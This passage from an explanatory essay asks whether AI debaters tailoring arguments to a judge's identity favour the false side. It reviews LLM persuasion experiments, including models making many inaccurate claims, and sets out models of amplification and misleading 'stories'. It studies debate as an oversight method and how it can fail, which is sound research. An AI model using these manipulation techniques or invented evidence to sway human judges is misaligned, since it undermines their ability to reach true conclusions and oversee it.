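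The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points. In those conversations, the models made 22 claims on average, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

The evidence suggests that models make more mistakes when they have to produce many claims, rather than that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, and it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones made a model more persuasive.

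*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later set of experiments with newer models, also links persuasion to the number of claims made. The researchers matched models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers didn't vary whether the models had personal data, so these results don't measure any gain from tailoring. They also found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and readers' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

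Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) also made some models write messages as short as the debaters' own, and as slowly. The models then made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and their advantage over debaters the researchers had coached disappeared. A debate normally gives both sides the same word limit, so neither can win just by writing more, and what each side chooses to say may matter more than it did in these conversations. Readers also had no opponent to point out errors, whereas a debate judge would.

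### Why other experiments disagree

Smaller experiments on personalisation have reported gains, losses and no difference in persuasiveness. They also differ in what they compared and measured, what information the model had about the reader, and how it interacted with them.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested messages by GPT-4 on four policy issues. Some participants read a 200-word message tailored to between one and nine of their demographic and political attributes. Others read either a message tailored to attributes they didn't have or an untailored message. On average, the correctly tailored message moved opinions by 4.83 points, the wrongly tailored one by 3.12 and the untailored one by 6.20.

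The correctly tailored message moved opinions 1.71 points more than the wrongly tailored one but 1.37 points less than the general message. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the wrongly tailored message did significantly worse than the general one. Without the general message for comparison, tailoring would have appeared to help. On one issue, sanctions against China, the correctly tailored message did clearly worse than the general one, moving opinions by 7.29 points against 11.94.

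Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, also used both comparisons. Participants read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were general, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to the opposite profile. Posts for the wrong profile did worse in one experiment (658 participants), and personalised posts did better in the other (642 participants). The first result resembles the backfire that Reinero and colleagues reported.

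Personality and values might be more useful to a persuader than age or party. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 participants and found that ChatGPT's personalised messages were significantly more influential than its general ones. They matched messages to personality traits, political ideology and moral foundations, often with only a short instruction naming the trait. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) reported four studies of political advertisements matched to personality. But the studies that used psychological data also differ from those that used demographic data in their subjects, formats and measures, so the kind of data may not explain why their results differ.

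A model could also use information that the reader never chose to share. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets talked with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against opinions they held. In some conversations, the chatbot received measurements of the wearer's heart rate and pupils. Participants moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had these measurements (interval 0.06 to 1.07).

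The chatbot in those conversations also had instructions to infer the participant's state and adapt to it. In an earlier check, judges saw signs of adaptation to emotion in 99.6% of comparisons when the chatbot had both measurements and instructions, 15.1% when it had only the instructions, and 2.8% when it had only the measurements. The chatbot evidently needed the instructions to use the measurements. But since the main experiment always supplied both, some of the gain could come from telling the chatbot to adapt.

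In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message. Personal data may be less useful in a conversation than in a single message, because a participant who replies soon reveals what he cares about, and even a model that started without personal data can adapt to him. A long conversation also has room for many arguments, and a reader who sees 25 claims is likely to meet the few that matter to him whether or not the model knew which they were. If so, making many arguments can partly substitute for tailoring them, and personal data should help most when space is short, as it was for GPT-4 in the debates run by Salvi and colleagues. No experiment covered here varied both length and personal data to test this.

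*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared customised and interactive messages with a general message in two studies of controversial American issues. Neither type was clearly more persuasive than the general message. This result fits the small effect of personalisation in the larger experiments, but not the large effect of conversation.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that matching political advertisements to people's personalities produced small gains in how persuasive people thought the advertisements were. Hackenburg and Margetts instead measured people's opinions on the policy.

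Wei and colleagues measured both how persuasive participants rated the chatbot and how far their opinions moved. Participants rated it less persuasive in the second half of the session, after learning about the sensors, but the shift in their opinions did not shrink. Donations are a different outcome, since people may give a few cents to a charity without changing any belief. None of these experiments asked participants to pick the correct answer to a question.

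The table gives the comparison closest to a tailoring gain in each experiment.

| Experiment | What the persuader knew | Format | Compared with | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, as corrected | Six demographic and political facts | Three-stage debate | GPT-4 without the facts | Odds of agreement up 48.7% (−2.9% to 127.6%) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes with demographics and politics | Conversation | Models without the information | 0.43 points out of 100 (0.22 to 0.64) |
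| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political attributes | One 200-word message | General message | −1.37 points out of 100, not significant |
| Matz and colleagues | Personality, ideology or moral foundations | Written messages | General messages | Significantly more influence |
| Simchon and colleagues | Personality | Political advertisements | General or mismatched versions | Small gain in rated persuasiveness |
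| Argyle and colleagues | Details for customising the message | Written messages | General message | No clear gain |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics and religiosity | Short posts by people and GPT-4.5 | General posts | Gain in one of two experiments |
| Wei and colleagues | Heart rate and pupil size | Spoken conversation | No measurements and no instructions to adapt | 0.57 points on a seven-point scale (0.06 to 1.07) |

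Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. The interval for Salvi and colleagues' corrected result easily includes a gain as small as the one in the largest test. Hackenburg and Margetts found an average loss but couldn't rule out a small gain.

### When does personalisation work?

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the ChatGPT studies with positive results, objected to the conclusions people might draw from Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment. In a letter to the journal, they argued that researchers should ask when generative AI can improve personalised persuasion, not whether it can. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, restate the letter's two explanations for their result. GPT-4 might not have personalised its messages enough, and simple demographic facts might reveal too little about what persuades a person, compared with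 rich psychological data.

Hackenburg and Margetts accepted the first explanation. Participants who read a message tailored to them were only about 4 percentage points more likely than others to say that it would appeal to someone somewhat like themselves. They rejected the second because political scientists have long found that party, race, age and gender shape people's opinions, and campaigns can obtain these facts about voters. They agreed that other methods might work better, and said personalisation with current models was "clearly not *guaranteed*" to help.

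*Persuasion with Large Language Models* offers a more general argument for asking when and how much personal data help. A persuader who has personal data can always ignore them and send the best general message, so the best possible use of the data can never do worse than that message.

Let p(m, r) be how far message m moves reader r. The best general message is the single m with the highest average p(m, r) over all readers. Perfect tailoring picks the best m for each reader. Its average p(m, r) is always at least as high as the best general message's, and the two are equal if the same message is best for everyone.

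Suppose that argument A moves half of all readers by 8 points and the other half by 6, and that argument B does the reverse. Sending everyone the same argument gains 7 points on average, and perfect tailoring gains 8. If personal data let the model choose the better argument for only 75% of readers, tailoring gains 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 6 = 7.5 points. If the tailored version also loses a point because it sounds like a stereotype, the gain falls to 6.5, less than from ignoring the data. A perfect persuader is guaranteed to do at least as well with the data as without it, but the models in these experiments were not perfect. GPT-4 could have moved opinions further by sending everyone its general message about China.

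Tailoring makes a message more persuasive only if readers respond differently to the same arguments, the data show who responds to what, and the model can use the data without weakening the message. The evidence on the first condition is mixed. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research in which political messages moved different kinds of people by similar amounts. They also cite the most extensive earlier test of targeting, which found a clear advantage on some issues but not others. In their own experiment, people aged 46 or over responded more to the tailored messages than younger people did, but gender, education and party made no significant difference.

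More data about the reader didn't help much. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, each extra attribute added an average of 0.13 points, not significantly different from zero, and messages tailored to nine attributes did no better than messages tailored to one. The larger experiments in 2025 are a harder test for Teeny and Matz, because they gave models people's own reasons for their opinions. The gain still never exceeded one point, though such reasons are presumably more useful in an argument than personality.

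Those experiments didn't supply personality scores or measured moral values, so they don't show whether such data would help more. The positive results of Matz and colleagues suggest that it might. But of the two climate experiments that matched messages to people's self-reported values, one found a modest gain and the other found none.

The third condition may change fastest. Most of these experiments used GPT-4 or other models from 2025 or earlier, and Hackenburg and Margetts expected their result to be a lower limit on what models could do with personal data. Newer models might understand a person better and write with fewer clichés. But better models also write better general messages, and the gain from tailoring is how much more persuasive a tailored message is than a general one.

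Teeny and Matz are right that one experiment with demographic data can't show that personalisation fails. But the claim that it works under the right conditions helps a debater only if someone can name those conditions in advance. O'Keefe and Hoeken mostly couldn't do so for other persuasion techniques, and researchers experimenting with language models haven't done much better so far.

For debate, the most important condition is whether the reader already opposes the conclusion. In the experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, the differences between models depended on participants' initial attitudes, but every model's text was personalised, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of tailoring. Wei and colleagues always had their chatbot argue against the participant's view, as the true side must in a clash case, and found a gain from tailoring, though with only 24 participants.

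The average of 0.43 points pools participants who already leaned towards the model's position with those who leaned against it, so it doesn't show which group gained more. If people who already agreed gained more, tailoring would mainly amplify existing views. If people who disagreed gained more, it would work more like threat reduction, and could help the true side persuade a judge such as the haulier.

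## How does identity change the weight a judge gives to evidence?

A judge who leans against the true answer may simply think it unlikely, in which case good evidence should change his mind. But he may also read the evidence differently because of the conclusion it supports. Psychologists use the term identity-protective cognition for people's tendency to scrutinise a fact more closely when accepting it would lower their standing in their group.

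In experiments, readers weighed the same arguments differently depending on who presented them and what remedy the arguments seemed to support. It is less clear whether readers do this to protect an identity. Much of the evidence is also consistent with readers reasoning sensibly from different beliefs and trusting different sources, and a debater's tailoring should affect such readers differently.

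### Why a wrong belief can be the safer one

Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues argue in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* that a person may do better by sharing his group's belief, even if it is false. One citizen's belief about climate change has no real effect on the risks he faces from it, but a belief that marks him as disloyal can damage his relations with people he relies on for emotional and material support. Kahan and colleagues think people adopt their group's beliefs mostly without noticing, by picking up cues such as an argument's emotional tone and the speaker's apparent values. Good reasoning skills don't necessarily help, because a skilled reasoner is also better at finding grounds to reject an unwelcome fact.

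The haulier's view of the exhaust rule doesn't change the town's air, but it could make his next trade association meeting uncomfortable. He might ask whether the two hospitals count asthma admissions the same way, then accept the inhaler explanation without question. His question about the hospitals is fair, but it is biased to question only one side.

Both debaters can therefore try to change how threatening the unwelcome answer feels to the judge, as well as argue about the evidence. The debater defending the false answer can remind him what his colleagues would think of the unwelcome one (amplification). The debater defending the true answer can show him that a good haulier could accept it (threat reduction).

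Most factual questions carry no such social risk. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, contrasts two vaccines against viruses that can spread through sex. While American state legislatures fought over requiring the HPV vaccine for schoolgirls, the national vaccination rate for hepatitis B stayed above 90%. Many of the same families presumably accepted the hepatitis B vaccine and distrusted the HPV vaccine. A debater may therefore be able to create a conflict between identity and evidence by linking a factual question to group loyalties it didn't previously involve.

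### Two advocates and one vaccine

*Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment that is the closest human analogue of two debaters with identities chosen for the judge. The experiment concerned the dispute over vaccinating girls against HPV, which causes cervical cancer. American health officials recommended the vaccine for girls at 11 or 12, but opponents said that it might have hidden side effects and encourage unprotected sex.

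The researchers surveyed 1,538 American adults and placed them on two scales of values, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian. They expected hierarchical individualists to see more risk in the vaccine, because a mandatory programme might seem to condone teenage sex and interfere with private decisions, and egalitarian communitarians to see more benefit.

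One group of 254 people gave their views without reading any arguments. Another 252 read a paragraph for vaccination and a paragraph against it, side by side, from two unnamed policy experts. The remaining 1,032 read the same two paragraphs, each below the photograph and book titles of a fictional professor. Each of the four professors represented a different combination of values. The hierarchical individualist had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood*, and the egalitarian communitarian *People Before Profit!* All four were white men, so that race and gender would not affect the comparison. Each reader saw two of the professors, chosen at random and randomly assigned to opposite sides.

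Readers then answered seven questions, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 4. Higher scores mean a reader saw more risk relative to benefit.

| What readers saw | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments from unnamed experts | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Matched advocates: each group sees its own kind of professor argue the side it was expected to favour | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
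| Advocates equally close to the reader's values | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |
| Crossed advocates: each group sees its own kind of professor argue the other side | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |

These figures are regression estimates for people one standard deviation from the average on both scales. Crossing the advocates reduced the gap by 0.67 points compared with matching them. The standard error was 0.24, so the true reduction could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 1.1. Comparisons between the first two rows and the others are less reliable because the researchers collected the answers for the first two rows in April 2007 and the rest in August.

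Crossing the advocates almost eliminated the disagreement by moving the two groups toward each other, but only one group moved closer to the medical advice. If we take that advice as correct, the hierarchical individualist is in a clash case, and his judgment improved. He saw 0.34 points less risk with crossed advocates than with matched ones. The egalitarian communitarian is in a congenial case, and she saw 0.33 points more risk. Balanced arguments didn't improve accuracy either. Average perceived risk was 2.31 without arguments and 2.81 after the two anonymous paragraphs.

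The results also can't show whether the false side gains more from a well-chosen spokesperson. The researchers used the formula

perceived risk = 1.43 + 0.42 × hierarchy + 0.14 × individualism + 0.19 × (distance to the vaccine's advocate − distance to its opponent)

Distance here is how far the reader's values are from the professor's. Using a single coefficient, 0.19, for both professors means assuming that moving either one closer to the reader has the same effect. The average in the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues has the same limitation. Reanalyzing the vaccine data with a separate coefficient for each professor could test this assumption.

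A real debate would also differ from the study, in which readers saw one paragraph from each side with no rebuttals and rated risks instead of choosing an answer. The researchers assigned the professors at random, but a judge may suspect that a debater picked its spokesperson for effect. Kahan and colleagues warn that people who notice such staging may take it as a sign that the argument is weak. Their example is Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, who ordered HPV vaccination for schoolgirls in 2007. The legislature overturned the order after it emerged that the vaccine's manufacturer had contributed to his campaign.

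### The same evidence with a different remedy

A debater can also change what an answer seems to commit the judge to. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy among Democrats, independents and Republicans. They note that opposition to the policies could reduce belief in climate change, so it isn't clear which attitude causes the other.

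Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, tested this by giving Republicans and Democrats the same scientific claim, that global temperatures would rise 3.2 degrees this century, followed by different policy responses. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) gives the results. When the response was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, for instance through green technology, 55% did. The policy response made no difference to Democrats.

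Liberals reacted similarly when the proposed answer to violent break-ins was looser gun laws. Supporters of gun control were then more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

The 33-percentage-point difference among Republicans is very large for a change of a few sentences, and the estimate is probably imprecise because each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants. If half of the largest sample were Republicans, split evenly between the two remedies, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15 to 50 points.

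Campbell told VICE News that the effect is "about ideology not about party membership". If so, solution aversion depends on a person's values as much as their identity. The free-market economist, who belongs to no hauliers' association, might also doubt the admission figures because he dislikes what they would justify. A debater who knew only the judge's values could then exploit or ease the conflict.

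*Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) reports a much larger experiment on the same idea, with 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Geoengineering means large-scale technical intervention in the climate, such as spraying clouds to reflect sunlight. The researchers expected it to appeal to hierarchical individualists because it presents climate change as a problem for human ingenuity to solve instead of a reason to restrain industry.

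Each participant first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on carbon emissions. In another, the same scientists called for research into geoengineering. The third was about who should pay for traffic lights. All participants then read an article reporting that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere longer than earlier studies had estimated, and they rated how sound the research was.

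The two groups disagreed less about the research after the geoengineering story than after the emissions story. The geoengineering story raised hierarchical individualists' ratings by 0.17 standard deviations and lowered egalitarian communitarians' by 0.20, so the average hardly changed. The vaccine experiment showed the same pattern. A debater who used this frame to argue for the true side would gain with hierarchical individualist judges and lose with egalitarian communitarian ones.

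Comparing the climate stories with the traffic-light story shows how much of this was threat reduction. The regression coefficients in Kahan and colleagues' working paper imply that the gap between the groups was roughly 1.7 standard deviations after the emissions story, 1.4 after the traffic-light story and 1.2 after the geoengineering story. More than half of the difference between the two climate stories therefore comes from the emissions story widening the gap. The researchers describe the gaps after the geoengineering and traffic-light stories as comparable. The results are better evidence that an unwelcome remedy provokes people than that a welcome one reassures them.

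Kahan and colleagues reply that real life has no equivalent of the traffic-light condition, because people usually hear about climate science while arguing over what to do. That defence is fair for climate change, but a debater may be able to leave remedies out. In the haulier's case, the side arguing for the truth only has to show that the rule reduced admissions, so it could avoid mentioning further rules.

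The geoengineering story narrowed the gap between the two groups only in how they rated the research. It left participants as a whole slightly more concerned about climate change (by 0.13 standard deviations) than the traffic-light story did. But the gap between the groups' beliefs about the risks of climate change did not differ significantly between the three stories. This matters in debate because a judge has to decide which answer is right, and he may respect evidence without changing his mind.

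Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the geoengineering story misrepresented scientific opinion. In the story, a fictional scientific academy called geoengineering more effective than stricter emission limits. An honest debater would need a frame that is both reassuring and true, and there may not always be one.

Later work suggests smaller effects. Voelkel and colleagues ran five replication studies of three highly cited messaging strategies, with 3,216 participants, and found limited evidence that the strategies persuade. They then ran a large test of climate messages, with Campbell and Kay as co-authors. Democrats and Republicans should have differed more in that test if people's identities strongly shaped their response to short texts.

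### Could these readers simply be updating their beliefs?

The psychologists Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that many experiments of this kind can't separate identity protection from ordinary learning. People with different politics also hold different beliefs and trust different sources, so they can reach different conclusions from the same text without any wish to protect a group.

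Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes the difficulty clear:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the rule worked ÷ probability of the evidence if it did nothing)

Suppose the haulier thinks there is a 30% chance that the rule worked. The council then publishes the comparison with the next town. Assuming the figures are honest, he would be certain to see them if the rule worked and would have a one-in-six chance of seeing them if it did nothing. The evidence therefore multiplies his odds that the rule worked by 6, which raises the probability to 72%.

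Now suppose he wants to protect his standing, so he finds fault with the figures until they count for only a third as much. They then double his odds, and he ends at 46%.

Another haulier has no such motive, but he thinks there is a 40% chance that the council would publish figures like these whatever had happened. He therefore puts the chance of seeing them if the rule did nothing at 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4, or one half. The figures again double his odds, and he also ends at 46%, so an experimenter who saw only the two men's answers couldn't tell which of them had the motive.

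The vaccine experiment is open to this objection. After reading the anonymous arguments, hierarchical individualists rated the risk 0.71 points higher and egalitarian communitarians 0.30 points higher. The two groups may have given the arguments different weight because they already disagreed about how far to trust drug regulators or how teenagers behave. Trusting a professor who shares one's values can also be sensible if one expects him to be more honest or to notice the same dangers. Kahan and colleagues attribute the effect to credibility but acknowledge that they don't know exactly how shared values produce it. They list threats to identity among the mechanisms that future studies should examine.

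The geoengineering experiment separates the accounts better, because the research article and the scientists commenting on it stayed the same. Kahan and colleagues compared their theory with one in which people weigh information rationally. The rational theory predicted that both climate stories would make readers trust the research more, because independent scientists had relied on it. That prediction failed, but it did not account for differences in how much readers trust those scientists. A reader who dislikes regulation may infer from the emissions story that the scientists endorsing the research want more regulation, and discount their endorsement. An egalitarian communitarian may react in the same way to scientists who favour geoengineering.

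Solution aversion is harder to explain as ordinary learning, because a proposal for a carbon tax is not evidence about how fast the planet is warming. A suspicious reader might still think that people who want a tax have a reason to exaggerate the problem. To rule out this explanation, an experimenter could have someone unconnected to the scientists propose the tax, and check that readers' trust in the scientists stayed the same.

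### What each account predicts for tailoring

The two accounts agree about some kinds of tailoring and disagree about others.

| What the debater does | If the judge protects his identity | If the judge updates from his beliefs and trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses a spokesperson like him | He gives the argument more weight | He gives the argument more weight |
| Presents an unwelcome answer as compatible with his group, without new evidence | He scrutinises it less and accepts it more easily | He changes little, unless the frame makes him trust the speaker more |
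| Reminds him that his group rejects the answer | He scrutinises the evidence for it harder | He changes only as far as he thinks his group knows something |
| Adds evidence that he can check himself | He looks for other flaws, and the frame still matters | He relies less on trust, and the frame matters less |

Both accounts predict that a well-chosen spokesperson will persuade, so the vaccine experiment can't distinguish between them. In the Bayesian example, if a fellow haulier presents the figures and the judge now sees only a 10% chance that they are meaningless, his probability rises from 46% to 63%. The side arguing for a false claim can use the same method, for instance by having a respected haulier say that the council always publishes figures like these.

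Value-laden wording may be a poor way to earn trust. Gligorić and colleagues found that their tailored messages did not change American conservatives' trust in scientists. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* describes two methods from earlier work that require no knowledge of the reader. People credited scientists with more expertise when the scientists gave both sides of an argument, and found them more trustworthy after reading short biographies of them.

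The accounts differ most over evidence that a judge can verify. Suppose the haulier looks up both towns' admissions in hospital records that he trusts. If he is only updating his beliefs, he should reach 72% no matter who presents the figures or how they word them, and neither debater should gain much from tailoring. If he is protecting his place among the hauliers, he may find something else to question, and a frame that makes the answer easier to accept could still help persuade him. An experiment could test this by showing judges evidence they can verify for an unwelcome answer and varying only the frame.

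## What would make tailoring favour the false side?

When the truth conflicts with a judge's loyalties and both debaters tailor their arguments to the judge, tailoring favours the false side only if that side strengthens the pull of those loyalties more than the true side weakens it. When the truth fits the judge's loyalties, the same imbalance helps the true side, because it is now the side appealing to them. The overall harm therefore depends on how often the truth is unwelcome to the judge.

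Theories of persuasion from economics and computer science give some reasons to expect tailoring to favour the false side. In the economic theories, it is usually easier to keep a judge near the answer he already favours than to move him away from it. The main protection in these theories is evidence that allows only one reading.

### A simple model of one judge

The following model is an illustration with made-up numbers. It expresses the judge's opinion in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds he gives to the true answer. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% chance, and positive values mean he leans towards the truth. The scale is convenient because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their effects on the log-odds add up.

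Let e be the net effect of everything except identity, including the judge's prior belief and the evidence from both debaters. Let c be the pull of his identity. Before any tailoring, his log-odds for the true answer are

clash case: e − c

congenial case: e + c

In the earlier Bayes' rule example, the haulier who protected his standing doubled his odds after seeing the figures, when he should have multiplied them by 6. For him, c would be ln 6 − ln 2, or about 1.1.

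The side that the judge's identity favours can use amplification, which adds an amount a to its log-odds. The other side can use threat reduction, which removes a share r of identity's pull and so recovers rc. If both sides tailor, the log-odds for the true answer become

clash case: e − c − a + rc

congenial case: e + c + a − rc

In the clash case, the false side gains a and the true side gains rc, so the false side gains more only if a > rc. In the congenial case, the true side gains more under the same condition. If amplification is stronger than threat reduction, tailoring favours whichever side already fits the judge's identity, whether or not that side is true.

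Suppose that e = 1, c = 0.8, a = 0.5 and r = 0.25. Without identity, the judge would give the true answer odds of about 2.7 to 1, or 73%. In a clash case, his identity cuts those odds by more than half. Amplification multiplies the favoured side's odds by about 1.65, while threat reduction recovers 0.2 and multiplies the other side's odds by about 1.22. Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−L)), which gives these chances that the judge picks the true answer:

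| Who tailors | Clash case | Congenial case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 55% | 86% |
| Only the false side | 43% | 83% |
| Only the true side | 60% | 91% |
| Both sides | 48% | 89% |

In the clash case, tailoring gains the false side 12 percentage points and the true side 5, so when both sides tailor, a judge who leaned slightly towards the truth ends up leaning slightly against it.

With these values of a and c, the true side would gain more from tailoring than the false side if threat reduction removed more than 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8) of identity's pull. For example, if r were 0.75, tailoring by both sides would raise the true answer's chance in the clash case from 55% to 57%.

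A stronger identity could favour either side. If amplification adds the same 0.5 for every judge, the true side has more to recover when the judge's identity is stronger, and it gains more than the false side once c passes 2. But at c = 2 the true answer starts with only a 27% chance, so the true side could gain more from tailoring and still usually lose. Amplification probably also grows with identity, since a debater can do little with a loyalty that the judge hardly feels. If a is always some multiple k of c, the condition becomes k > r, which doesn't depend on the strength of the judge's identity.

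The model also assumes the two debaters' efforts don't interfere with each other. In a real debate, one side's reply could weaken the other's tailoring, which would change a or r.

### Why accuracy can fall when the shifts cancel

Now let q be the share of questions that are clash cases. If both sides tailor, the average shift in log-odds towards the false answer is

q(a − rc) − (1 − q)(a − rc) = (2q − 1)(a − rc)

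In the example, tailoring shifts the judge by 0.3 towards the false answer in clash cases and by 0.3 towards the true answer in congenial ones. When half the questions are clash cases, these shifts average to zero, but the judge's average accuracy still falls from 70.4% to 68.3%.

This happens because the curve relating log-odds to probability is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%. Near a probability p, a small shift in log-odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times the shift, and this multiplier is 0.25 at 55% but only 0.12 at 86%. A shift of 0.3 therefore lowers the judge's chance of being right by 7.5 percentage points in the clash case, where it starts at 55%, but raises it by only 3.3 points in the congenial case, where it starts at 86%.

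When both sides tailor, the judge acts as though the pull of his identity had changed from c to c + a − rc, or from 0.8 to 1.1 in the example. If half the questions are clash cases and the evidence favours the truth, a stronger pull always lowers average accuracy, whatever the exact numbers are. The judge in the example would be right 73.1% of the time with no pull, but only half the time with an overwhelming pull, because he would always choose the answer that suits his group. If r were 0.75, tailoring by both sides would reduce the pull to 0.7 and raise his accuracy to 71.0%.

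With the original numbers, tailoring by both sides lowers average accuracy if more than about 30% of the questions are clash cases, and raises it otherwise. Nobody knows this share for the questions developers might want to use debate for, and it would vary with the subject and the judge.

Invented claims work differently. If only the false side is willing to invent evidence, and this adds d to its log-odds, the average shift towards the false answer becomes

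(2q − 1)(a − rc) + d

The false side gains d in both kinds of case. If d were 0.3, the true answer's chance would fall to 40% in the clash case and return to 86% in the congenial one, for an average accuracy of 63.0%. An experiment could separate the two effects by measuring the shift towards the false answer in both kinds of case. Half the sum of the shifts would give d, and half the difference would give a − rc. Existing experiments provide only rough evidence about a, r and d.

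### Stories that fit what the judge already believes

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study persuaders who can't change the facts but can offer an interpretation of them. Lawyers do this when the prosecution and defence build opposing cases around the same evidence. Schwartzstein and Sunderam call each interpretation a model, but "story" avoids confusion with language models. A story gives the probability of seeing the known facts under each possible answer. In their theory, the listener adopts the story that fits best, where

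fit = sum over all answers of (prior probability of the answer × probability of the facts under that answer)

The listener then uses this story to update his beliefs by Bayes' rule.

A false story can fit the evidence better than the truth. In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two businesses fail and the next three succeed, though all five had the same chance of success. An investor who starts out thinking every possible chance equally likely should put the next venture's chance of success at 57%. A persuader tells him that things changed after the first two failures, so only the last three ventures count, which raises the estimate to 80%. The persuader's story makes the entrepreneur's record about five times as likely as the true one does (8.3% against 1.7%), so the investor adopts it even though he has heard the truth. If he were willing to consider any story, the persuader could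 get him to 99%.

The persuader has the advantage of choosing a story after seeing the record. A truthful speaker has to admit that much of the record was luck, and an account that relies heavily on luck never fits the record very well.

There is a limit to this, which follows from Bayes' rule:

new probability of an answer = prior probability × probability of the facts under that answer ÷ fit

The probability of the facts can't exceed 1, so a story's fit can't exceed the listener's prior probability for an answer divided by his new probability for it. The more a story raises his belief in an answer, the lower its maximum fit. Suppose the haulier starts out 30% sure that the exhaust rule worked. A story that makes him 90% sure it worked can have a fit of at most 0.3 / 0.9, or 33%. A story that makes him 90% sure it did nothing can have a fit of up to 0.7 / 0.9, or 78%. The false side in a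 clash case can therefore tell him better-fitting stories. Schwartzstein and Sunderam reach the same general conclusion, that a persuader does better against rivals when the audience already leans towards the persuader's answer.

The comparison with the next town shows how this could decide a debate. In the earlier example, the haulier was certain to see those figures if the rule worked and had a one-in-six chance of seeing them if it did nothing. That story has a fit of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1/6, or 42%, and raises his belief that the rule worked from 30% to 72%. The false side replies that the council would have published figures like these whether or not the rule worked. The figures are then certain either way, so this second story has a fit of 100%. The haulier adopts it because it fits better, and his belief stays at 30%.

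Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that when two persuaders want to move a listener in opposite directions and he will consider any story, the only stable outcome is that he keeps his prior belief. If one side tells a story that moves him, the other can offer one that moves him less and fits the evidence better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that this may be why a single conversation can change someone's political views while years of public argument don't.

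Debate has two persuaders of this kind. If the theory held in full, a judge would end every debate with the belief he started with, which would be wrong in clash cases and right in congenial ones. When the false side won, it would win because of the judge's prior belief, whether that belief came from his identity or from ordinary experience.

The true side can sometimes do better if it also chooses its story for how well it fits the record. In the example of the entrepreneur, one story leads to the correct belief but fits the record 29 times better than the truth does. If a speaker tells that story, a dishonest persuader can get the investor only to 76%, not 99%. But the story is untrue, so an honest debater can't tell it, even to give the investor a true belief. It also wouldn't help with the haulier, because no story that takes him to 72% can fit better than 42%, and the true story already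 fits that well.

A debate judge may be harder to mislead than the listener in this theory, who never thinks of a story himself, ignores the speakers' motives and commits to one story instead of weighing several. If the haulier first thought the two stories about the council equally likely and then weighted each by its fit, he would end at 42%, which is below 72% but above his prior belief. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also examine listeners who average over stories or distrust biased speakers, and report that their main results broadly hold.

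Facts that allow only one interpretation protect the listener better. With enough of them, no persuader can move the listener to a given false belief. Adding facts that are open to interpretation makes this kind of persuasion easier, because the persuader has more facts to reinterpret. A hospital record that the haulier trusts and can check himself could therefore help the true side more than several studies that the false side can reinterpret. This qualifies O'Keefe and Hoeken's finding that adding evidence is one of the few reliable ways to persuade.

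### Choosing a story for one listener

Schwartzstein and Sunderam also show why persuaders benefit from addressing listeners privately. A broker wants two investors, Pat and Oscar, to buy a fund that had high returns last year. Pat thinks there is a 20% chance the fund is good, and Oscar thinks there is a 40% chance. Each will buy if the broker raises their estimate above 50%.

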